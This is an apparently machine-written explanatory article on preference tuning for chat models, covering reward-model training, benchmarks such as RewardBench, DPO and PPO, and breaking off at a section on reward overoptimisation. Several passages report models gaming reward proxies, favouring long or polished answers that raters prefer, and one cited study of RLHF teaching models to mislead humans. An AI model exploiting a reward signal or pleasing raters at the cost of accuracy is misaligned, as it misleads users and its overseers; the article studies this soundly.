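# Reward-model tuning for helpfulness and how chat benchmarks judge the result

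## What preference tuning is and what "helpful" can mean

Preference tuning is a late stage of training in which developers push a chat model towards the answers people prefer. By then the model has most of its knowledge and can hold a conversation, but it can answer in many possible ways, and tuning settles which it gives. Developers usually call the aim "helpfulness". A "helpful" answer can mean one that pleases a rater on first reading, one that passes a fact-check, or one that does some good to the person who follows it, and these are often different answers.

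### From text predictor to chat model

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and repeating that step produces a completion (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). Training a model to predict the next token on a very large body of text yields a *base model*, which is fluent and has a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to answer users.

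In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. The model produced three more requests for stories. The researchers picked the prompt to illustrate this problem. GPT-3 was trained to predict web pages, where one writing exercise often follows another, so this output was consistent with its training.

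The simplest remedy is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which people write example answers and developers train the model to reproduce them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this. According to Lambert, this stage mostly teaches the model the question-and-answer format, along with some fixed sequences of words. But the examples contain no information about worse answers, so the model doesn't learn what to avoid.

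Preference tuning uses people's judgments about which answers are better. A rater reads a prompt with two candidate answers and marks the better one. The prompt, the answers and the label together make a *preference pair*. To collect pairs faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers at a time; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Developers use these pairs to train a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for answers that raters would probably prefer.

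The next step trains the chat model, known in reinforcement learning as the *policy*. The policy writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from the *reference model*, a copy from before the tuning. The reward model replaces human raters in this step, so the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels.

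The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, drops the separate reward model and, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, converts the preferences directly into a training objective for the policy. Both methods are forms of preference tuning.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

Suppose a tenant types, "My landlord won't give my deposit back. What do I do?" The reply should be right about the law, clear, calm, and short enough to read on a phone, but there is no agreed formula for weighing these qualities against each other to score a reply. However, a housing adviser who is shown two replies can probably choose between them in a minute or two.

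Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) argued in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that human feedback has its largest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), also at Anthropic, had already found some support for this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which compared models that learn from preferences with models that only imitate good examples. Learning from preferences did much better on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarisation, but made little difference on tasks where an answer simply passes or fails, such as writing code that has to run.

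Comparing two answers is also easier for a rater than scoring each one out of ten. Two raters who use a scale differently can still agree on which answer is better.

The resulting label records which answer the rater preferred but not why, so a rater who looked up the legal deadline and a rater who liked the numbered steps leave the same mark in the data. Raters also often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and to save money they collected only one label for most comparisons. Bai and colleagues measured about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

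### A short history

The method began with robots and video games. Researchers had been training systems on human ratings for years before *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. The goal was to handle tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but not demonstrate it, such as a backflip by a simulated robot whose body is unlike a human's. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds each time. About an hour of this was enough for the backflip. Rewarding every action by hand would have taken far too much human time, but with a learned reward model, people only had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

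Other researchers applied the technique to text, first for narrow jobs such as summarising. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to whatever customers typed. They trained InstructGPT using labels from a team of about 40 contractors. Raters preferred the answers of its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors whose labels weren't used in training showed much the same preference. Tuning the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

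### Its place in 2026

Preference tuning no longer dominates what happens after pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) recounts how the wider field of "post-training" developed around preference tuning and then expanded beyond it. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces this change from 2022 and 2023, when a recipe was a single sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. In 2024 open recipes added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for example by running tests on code or checking a sum. In 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning central, and by 2026 recipes had split into many specialist models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* calls verifiable rewards the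 dominant approach for reasoning models and for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

Preference tuning is still used for the part of an answer that no program can check. For example, no unit test can grade an answer to the tenant's question. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training failures, writes that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgement.

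Current recipes still include such a stage, sometimes with very little human input. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, tunes its policy against a ready-made reward model to get concise, helpful and harmless final answers. The prompts come from the dataset that Anthropic's crowdworkers produced for Bai and colleagues four years earlier, but the training doesn't use the crowdworkers' labels, since the reward model supplies every score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes another option, which is to break quality down into a written rubric, have a language model assess each criterion, and combine the results into a reward. This makes the criteria explicit, but the training then depends heavily on how well the language model grades.

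Developers also need to know whether the tuned model is better than its rivals. There is no formula for this in open-ended chat, so most chat benchmarks rely on preferences too. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard replace the human rater with an *automated judge*, a language model prompted to say which answer is better. On Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between two anonymous models. A model can score well and still have an obvious fault. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 newsletter post by a developer of open models, reported that some of the team's own models were "extremely yappy" despite high scores on AlpacaEval, including the version that corrects for length.

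### Three meanings of "helpful"

Early definitions of "helpful" were stricter than later practice. Askell and colleagues defined a helpful assistant as one that makes a clear attempt at the task, as concisely and efficiently as possible, asks for details it needs, and redirects requests that rest on a misunderstanding. They treated accuracy as part of honesty, a separate criterion. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) interprets their framework as basing both criteria on human interests, with honesty mattering partly because it contributes to helpfulness.

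When collecting preference data, researchers left most of the definition of "helpful" to the raters. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide what the word meant. Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, but their main measure was still which answer the contractors preferred. They also changed the instructions, asking contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

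Suppose the tenant could get either of two answers (both are invented, as is the law in the tenant's town). The long answer is 400 words, with an opening line of sympathy, headings, numbered steps and a letter ready to copy at the end. It states in bold that the landlord must return the money within 30 days. That deadline is wrong for this town, and the answer omits a free dispute service that accepts claims only for a limited time. The short answer is a single plain paragraph. It says that deadlines depend on the place and asks where the tenant lives. It advises a written demand and photographs of the flat, then the dispute service, then court. It warns about the time limit but doesn't include a letter.

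If "helpful" means preferred at first sight by a rater, the long answer probably wins. It looks thorough and sounds kind, and a rater with many comparisons to get through has no reason to look up deposit law in a town they may never have heard of. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only honest answers, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, even though a dead link is easier to catch than a wrong deadline.

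"Helpful" can also mean correct and complete when checked. In this sense the short answer wins, once somebody who knows the local rules has checked both. The same Anthropic team found that its reward model failed on this kind of case. Asked how American presidential elections work, one answer admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other was fluent but gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs out of 538. The reward model strongly preferred the fluent answer. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer, and the reward model had trained only on text from language models, so the example may overstate how often this happens. Preference and accuracy often rise together. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). But one can change without the other.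 In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), a model rewarded only for being right became more accurate, while human approval rose slightly or fell.

Which answer is more *useful to the person who acted on it* depends on the landlord. If the landlord forgot to return the money, the tenant with the long answer copies the letter, sends it and is paid by Friday despite the wrong deadline, while the tenant with the short answer means to write at the weekend and never does. If the landlord is withholding the money over a cleaning bill, the first tenant waits out 30 days that have no legal meaning and misses the dispute service's time limit, while the second files in time. Even an expert checker can't tell from the answers which case applies, and so could rank them correctly on accuracy but wrongly on outcome.

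Raters are poorly placed to judge this last kind of helpfulness. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their contractors had not written the prompts and might misread what the prompt writers wanted. They also asked contractors to mark potentially harmful answers, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tuned two copies of a small model as shopping assistants, with a language model playing the rater. They tuned one on the rater's immediate approval and the other on approval given after the rater had seen a simulated result of the purchase. Then 200 people shopped with one or the other for items whose features they could not see. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirements, and rated it again. The first model's average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65,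 and its regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the item, was 64%. The second model's average barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, and its regret rate was 23%.

The two assistants did about equally well on first impressions. The purchases were imaginary and the shoppers depended unusually heavily on the assistant, so the gap may not be the same size in ordinary chat. A fact-checker with the product list would also have caught false claims about what an item could do. The experiment is good evidence that first impressions can fail to reflect a bad outcome, but weaker evidence about cases like the forgetful landlord, where the less accurate answer gets the money back.

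## How a reward model learns to score answers

Developers build a reward model out of a chat model. Ouyang and colleagues took a supervised fine-tuned version of GPT-3 and removed its last layer, which converts the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. They trained the rest to output a single number. In the usual design, the network processes the prompt and the whole answer, and a small added layer computes the answer's score, or *reward*, as a weighted sum of the network's internal state at the answer's last token. The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. OpenAI's had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, partly to save computing and partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

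The added layer starts with random weights, so its first scores are meaningless. Raters choose between answers rather than scoring them, so training has to find scores that fit their choices.

### From choices to scores

The link between the two is a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each competitor has a strength, and the strengths determine how likely each is to win. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the Bradley-Terry model gives

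$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ leaves an expression that depends only on the gap between the rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The function σ is the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives nearly 100%.

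Training searches for the weights that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into something to minimise. Each preference pair then contributes

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

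Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the long reply to the tenant at 2.0 and the short reply at 0.8. The gap is 1.2, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the long reply is σ(1.2), or 77%. If the rater did prefer it, the loss is −ln 0.77, or 0.26. If the rater preferred the short reply, which had a predicted chance of 23%, the loss is 1.46. A model that gave both replies the same score would have a loss of 0.69 either way.

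Each training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.23 in the first case and 0.77 in the second. The surprising label therefore has more than three times the effect of the expected one, and pairs the model already predicts correctly with high confidence hardly change it.

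The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change the result. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift all the scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero. The shift could differ from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a pair share a prompt. If a reply about deposits scores 1.5 and a poem scores 0.5, that therefore doesn't show that the reply is better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry approach as still dominant and warns that the absolute value of such a reward has no probabilistic meaning.

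When OpenAI's contractors ranked nine answers to a prompt, each answer appeared in eight of the resulting pairs. Shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, meaning that it fitted the training pairs at the expense of new ones. Training on all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this and took much less computation, since the network had to process each answer only once.

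### How disagreement limits accuracy

Another rater might have given the same pair the opposite label. If 77 out of 100 raters prefer the long reply, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 1.2, and training cannot bring that average below 0.54. The gap in scores therefore partly measures how much raters agree, so a small improvement that every rater notices can produce a larger gap than a big improvement that half of them miss.

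InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. To test how well reward models could predict the choices of new contractors, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy. For the unseen contractors, accuracy was 69.6%, almost as high as the rate at which contractors agreed with one another.

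A perfect reward model could predict a contractor's choice somewhat better than another contractor could, because it would always predict the majority view. How much better depends on how disagreement is spread across the comparisons. If every comparison were equally hard, 72.6% agreement would mean that each contractor sided with the majority about 84% of the time, which would be the ceiling on the model's accuracy. If contractors were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling would be about 73%. The real ceiling is somewhere between these, so an accuracy in the low seventies on this kind of data doesn't by itself mean that something went wrong in training.

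The labels don't include the raters' reasons, so the reward model has to infer what mattered from patterns across many similar pairs. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls this difficulty causal ambiguity. If longer or more heavily formatted answers tend to win, the model can learn to reward length and formatting too.

### Ratings instead of choices

Developers can get more information from raters by having them rate each answer separately and training the reward model to predict the ratings. This is *regression*, and its usual loss is the squared error. If raters give an answer 3 for helpfulness and the model predicts 2.4, the loss is 0.6 squared, or 0.36. A regression score can be interpreted on its own. On a scale from 0 to 4, a prediction near 4 represents a perfectly helpful answer, whatever the prompt.

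Until 2024 nobody could compare the two methods fairly, because no public dataset had both ratings and choices purposely collected for the same answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), from NVIDIA, provided both. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose between the answers, marked the winner as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. At least three people independently annotated most pairs.

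The choices contained information that the ratings did not include. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators showed a consistent preference for one in 45.5% of cases.

These annotators also disagreed a good deal. Their raw choices had a Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where those three were still far apart. They also dropped the pairs where the judgments averaged out to no preference, about a fifth of the total. This left 7,118 pairs and raised kappa to 0.878. Because the filtering achieved this by removing disagreement, the reward model had more consistent judgments to learn from but little evidence about answers that divide people.

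The team also tried two ways of using the strength of a preference. In the tenant example, the replies scored 2.0 and 0.8. If the annotators marked the long one "much better", the preference would have a strength of 3. The *margin* loss subtracts 3 from the gap between the scores before applying the sigmoid. This raises the loss from 0.26 to 1.95 and pushes the scores at least 3 apart. The *scaled* loss multiplies the ordinary loss by 3, giving 0.79, as if the pair had appeared three times in the data.

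To compare the results, the researchers used *RewardBench* (2024), a public test in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected answer. A reward model gets an item right if it gives the chosen answer the higher score. The test has 2,985 items in four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), and the overall score is the average of the four accuracies. All the models below started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta.

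| How the reward model was trained | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

The best regression model and the best pure Bradley-Terry model scored 0.3 points apart, which is about nine items if every item counts equally. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format of the data matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in it. Combining the methods helped more. They trained a model to predict helpfulness ratings, then continued training it with the scaled loss on the choices, and it reached 93.7. Finally, they moved the weights further in the direction they had changed during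 the second stage, which raised the score to 94.1. The resulting model ranked first among more than 140 on the public leaderboard on 1 October 2024, and NVIDIA used it to tune the chat model Nemotron-70B.

The Bradley-Terry model's rewards had no fixed scale, and they ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7 on the RewardBench answers. Developers can use such a model to pick the best of ten answers to one prompt, but they need something like the regression model to discard every answer in a dataset that falls below a fixed standard.

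### Whether a high-scoring reward model is a good one

NVIDIA's closest rival on the leaderboard, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 93.8 overall but led on hard chat, 91.4 to 85.7. Wang and colleagues found that the two models scored within 2.2 points of each other on the parts of that category where humans had decided the right answer. On the parts where OpenAI's GPT-4 had decided it, NVIDIA's model trailed by between 10.8 and 19.2 points. Skywork's training data included judgments by GPT-4, so some of its lead may reflect skill at predicting GPT-4's judgments. NVIDIA had an interest in this explanation, but the scores fit it well.

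A more direct test is to tune a chat model with each reward model and see which result people prefer, though this costs far more. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test of nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored all the answers, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with another drawn at random from that reward model's ranking. They then used DPO, which trains directly on preferences, to tune a separate copy of the small model on each reward model's pairs. For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared these copies and a few untuned models without seeing their names, and cast 12,190 votes.

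Arena converts votes into a rating, the *Arena Score*, with the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use. The untuned model scored 1178. The copy tuned with the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216, but four of the nine tuned copies scored between 1172 and 1176, no better than the untuned model. One of those four was tuned with the Skywork model that had scored very close to NVIDIA's on RewardBench. Across these top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with tuning results.

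The nine reward models are a narrow sample, all chosen from the top of one leaderboard, and a couple of unusual cases could change the sign of a correlation. The experiment used a single small chat model and a single tuning method. Several of the researchers had also helped to develop the Athene models, although the voters couldn't have known which copy was which. Still, the result shows that near the top of the leaderboard in 2024, choosing a reward model by score could leave a developer with a chat model that people liked no better than the original. This doesn't mean that RewardBench scores are useless for separating good reward models from poor ones.

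The team used this experiment to build Preference Proxy Evaluations, a cheaper test meant to predict tuning results. It contains 16,038 votes from Arena and 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that a program can check. Simple accuracy at predicting individual votes was the most useful measure, and overall the new tests reached a correlation of 0.77 with the tuning results. Some of that correlation arises because Arena votes supplied both the test and the outcome. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena Scores for style, the measures based on votes predicted them slightly less well, while those based on correctness predicted them equally well. They also found that a reward model's weakest categories predicted tuning results better than its average did. Their explanation is that training can exploit a weakness in any domain.

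### RewardBench 2

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the test harder and checked it against two uses of a reward model. The original reused prompts from other benchmarks, including ones developers use to evaluate finished chat models. About 70% of the new prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of the six domains, a reward model must pick the one right answer from four, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. These domains include factual accuracy and following exact instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". The sixth, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should give "red" and "green" similar scores, both well above that of any wrong answer.

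Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original. The best averaged 84.1 but scored only 66.3 on exact instructions. Old and new scores matched more closely for the many reward models the researchers trained themselves than for other developers' models. The researchers took this as a sign that other developers may have fitted their models to the original, which could also help explain the negative correlation on Arena.

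RewardBench 2 first compared its scores with results from *best-of-N sampling*, in which a chat model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, with 16 answers per prompt, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

Reinforcement learning gave a very different result. The team tuned one chat model, Tulu 3 8B, with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that trained InstructGPT. Nine of the reward models were built from the same Tulu family and trained on similar prompts. They raised the chat model's average on nine tasks from 54.1 to between 59.5 and 60.7, a narrow range despite their own RewardBench 2 scores running from 49.8 to 68.7. Reward models trained on deliberately reversed labels did badly, and the worst lowered the average to 38.0.

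Of the 17 reward models, the one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was the best at picking among ready-made answers, scoring 72.9, but tuning with it raised the average only from 54.1 to 54.5. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training, so a fairly small mismatch was enough to spoil the result. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, which may be part of the reason. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own chat model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

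Frick's team counted votes, while Malik's team mostly tested tasks such as mathematics and coding. In both experiments, a benchmark score was a poor guide for choosing among decent reward models for training. RewardBench 2 is useful for screening out bad reward models and for choosing one to rank finished answers.

### Reward models that write before they score

All the models above except the automated judges read an answer and return a number directly. A *generative* reward model writes text, and a program extracts the verdict from it. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), the most common example is the automated judge. Developers can also train a model specially for the task. Writing out its reasoning lets the model work through a calculation or check a claim before it gives a verdict, and people can read the explanation.

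In an early experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models to write out the annotators' justifications before naming the better answer. The best version with full justifications scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for a version that only named the winner, and both did worse than the models that gave scores. The researchers cautioned that they had only about 6,600 free-form examples. Generating an explanation can also take hundreds of tokens, while a scoring model needs about as much computing as generating a single token.

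The following year, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reported more favourable results for prompted chat models in *RMB*, a benchmark covering 49 kinds of request. GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B-Instruct took the top two places, ahead of every specialised scoring model. However, GPT-4 supplied the benchmark's labels, which may have given an advantage to general chat models, especially those from the same company.

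*Think Twice* (2025) compared both types on three benchmarks. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which returns a score directly, got 95.1 on RewardBench, 70.9 on RM-Bench and 70.5 on RMB. The paper's own 14-billion-parameter model, which reasons in two turns before giving its verdict, got 92.1, 85.9 and 74.7. The gap was largest on RM-Bench, which, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), tests whether a reward model can detect subtle changes in content and resist style bias. One would expect reasoning to help there, because a wrong fact in a polished answer is easy to miss without checking.

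The two models had different starting points and training, so reasoning may not account for all of the 15-point difference on RM-Bench. *Think Twice* also reports that generative reward models don't consistently beat those that return a score directly. When Malik and colleagues had language models judge answers on a scale from 1 to 10, the models often gave several answers the same rating. A policy trained on those ratings can't learn which of the tied answers is better.

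A hybrid design avoids these ties. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), one network writes reasoning about the candidate answers, and a second reads the answers and the reasoning and gives each answer a score that can take any value. Training uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings. With two answers, Plackett-Luce reduces to the formula at the start of this section.

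### Written rubrics as rewards

Developers can also have a language model grade each answer against a written rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each prompt its own list of criteria, each with a weight, and in the simplest form the reward is a weighted sum:

$$r(x, y) = w_1 c_1(x, y) + w_2 c_2(x, y) + \dots + w_k c_k(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. A rubric for the tenant might give 0.4 for explaining that deadlines depend on the place, 0.3 for mentioning the dispute service, 0.2 for warning about its time limit and 0.1 for including a letter. The short reply scores 0.9 and the long one scores 0.1, however kind or well formatted the long one is. These scores depend on weights that somebody had to choose. If the letter were worth 0.6 and the other criteria shared the remaining 0.4, the long reply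 would score higher.

If the list has a single criterion that a program can check, the formula reduces to a verifiable reward. Rubrics extend the same kind of training to questions without a single checkable answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, describes systems that use material from the web to write criteria for each question. It also reports a study in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. A rubric can also penalise a solution that reaches a correct answer through bad reasoning.

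Separate criteria help a developer see where an answer failed, but they also create new ways for grading to go wrong. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested judges that use rubrics on RewardBench 2 and sorted their errors by type of rubric failure, with a separate category for errors that had other causes. A rubric can omit the dispute service, and a grader can misapply a good criterion. To apply the criterion "states the correct deadline", for example, the grader has to know the law in the tenant's town.

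## How the chat model is tuned, and why its answers grow longer

The reward model learned from a limited range of answers, so its scores become unreliable on text that looks very different from them. Training therefore rewards the policy for high scores but penalizes it for drifting away from the reference model. The size of this penalty determines how much a small error in the reward model, such as giving a long answer half a point too much, changes what users read.

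### The objective and its solution

For a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ gives each possible answer $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. Tuning looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

averaged over the training prompts. The first term is the average reward of the answers the policy writes, and the second is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

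$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero while the policy matches the reference model, and it grows large if the policy often writes answers that the reference model would almost never write. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) give a slightly more general form of it in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*:

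$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. No other policy does better, because the two terms of the objective combine to $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy doesn't affect the first part, and the KL divergence in the second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise.

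Suppose the reference model writes each of two equally good replies to the tenant half the time. One is longer, and the reward model scores it 0.5 higher. With β at 0.5, the longer reply's weight rises by a factor of $e^{1}$, or 2.7, relative to the shorter one's, so the tuned policy writes it 73% of the time. With β at 0.1, the factor is $e^{5}$, or 148, and the policy writes the longer reply over 99% of the time.

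Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means that about 62% of raters would prefer the longer reply. The policy matches that share only when β is 1. Lower values exaggerate the preference, so the policy can favor longer replies almost every time even when only a small majority of raters prefer them. The experiments below use β between 0.01 and 0.5. But reward models use different scales, so the same β can constrain the policy tightly with one reward model and loosely with another.

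### Four ways to get there

Nobody can compute the solution directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Developers approximate it instead.

The simplest method is best-of-*n* sampling, which doesn't change the reference model's weights and gives the user the highest-scoring of its *n* answers. In the tenant example, the user gets the shorter reply only if all *n* samples are short, so they get the longer one 75% of the time with two samples and 94% with four. The size of the bonus makes no difference here, since any bonus breaks the tie. Generating *n* answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so developers often use the method to select training examples instead of running it for each user.

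*REINFORCE*, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992, does change the weights. The policy writes an answer and the reward model scores it. The algorithm subtracts that answer's share of the KL penalty, $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which leaves a net reward $R$. It then subtracts a baseline $b$, for example the average net reward of several answers to the same prompt, and moves the weights in the direction

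$$(R - b) \, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The second factor is the direction that makes the answer more probable, so answers that score above the baseline become more likely and those that score below it become less likely.

Suppose the short reply scores 1.0 and the long one 1.5. At the start there is no KL penalty and the baseline is 1.25, so the long reply is 0.25 above it. Each update makes the long reply more common and raises its KL penalty. With β at 0.5, both replies have a net reward of 1.31 when the long reply reaches a probability of 73%. Neither is then above the baseline, and the policy settles at the exact solution.

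REINFORCE needs new answers for each update, and one unusual score can cause a large change. PPO makes several small updates on each batch of answers and limits how far they can go. For every token, it divides the probability under the updated policy by the probability at the time the policy wrote the answer. Calling this ratio ρ, PPO maximises

$$\min\left(\rho A, \; \text{clip}(\rho, 1 - \varepsilon, 1 + \varepsilon) \, A\right)$$

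Here $A$ is the *advantage*, which estimates how much better the result was than expected at that point in the answer, and ε is often 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.30, the formula gives no further credit for raising it above 0.36 until the policy has written a new batch. A separate network, the value model, predicts the reward from each point onwards, and this prediction is the baseline for the advantage. PPO therefore has to run the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model together. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes PPO as complex, unstable and inefficient compared with supervised training.

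DPO avoids most of this by turning the solution around. If π* is the best policy for some reward, then that reward must be

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward $Z(x)$ term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, this leaves

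$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Training on preference pairs now changes the policy directly, and β times the log ratio serves as an *implicit reward*. If 62% of raters prefer the longer of two replies, the implicit rewards of the two must differ by 0.5 to fit the raters' choices. With β at 0.1, the odds of writing the longer reply must rise 148-fold, which again brings its probability to 99%.

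Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. In *online* or *iterative* DPO, the policy generates new answers between rounds, the reward model scores them to select the best and worst, and training continues on these new pairs.

### Overoptimisation

All these methods raise a score that only estimates what people want. Overoptimisation begins when the score keeps rising but real quality doesn't. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) published the standard curves showing this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on preference pairs labelled by the gold model, optimised against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold one.

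The smaller model's score went on rising, while the gold score rose, flattened and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed simple curves:

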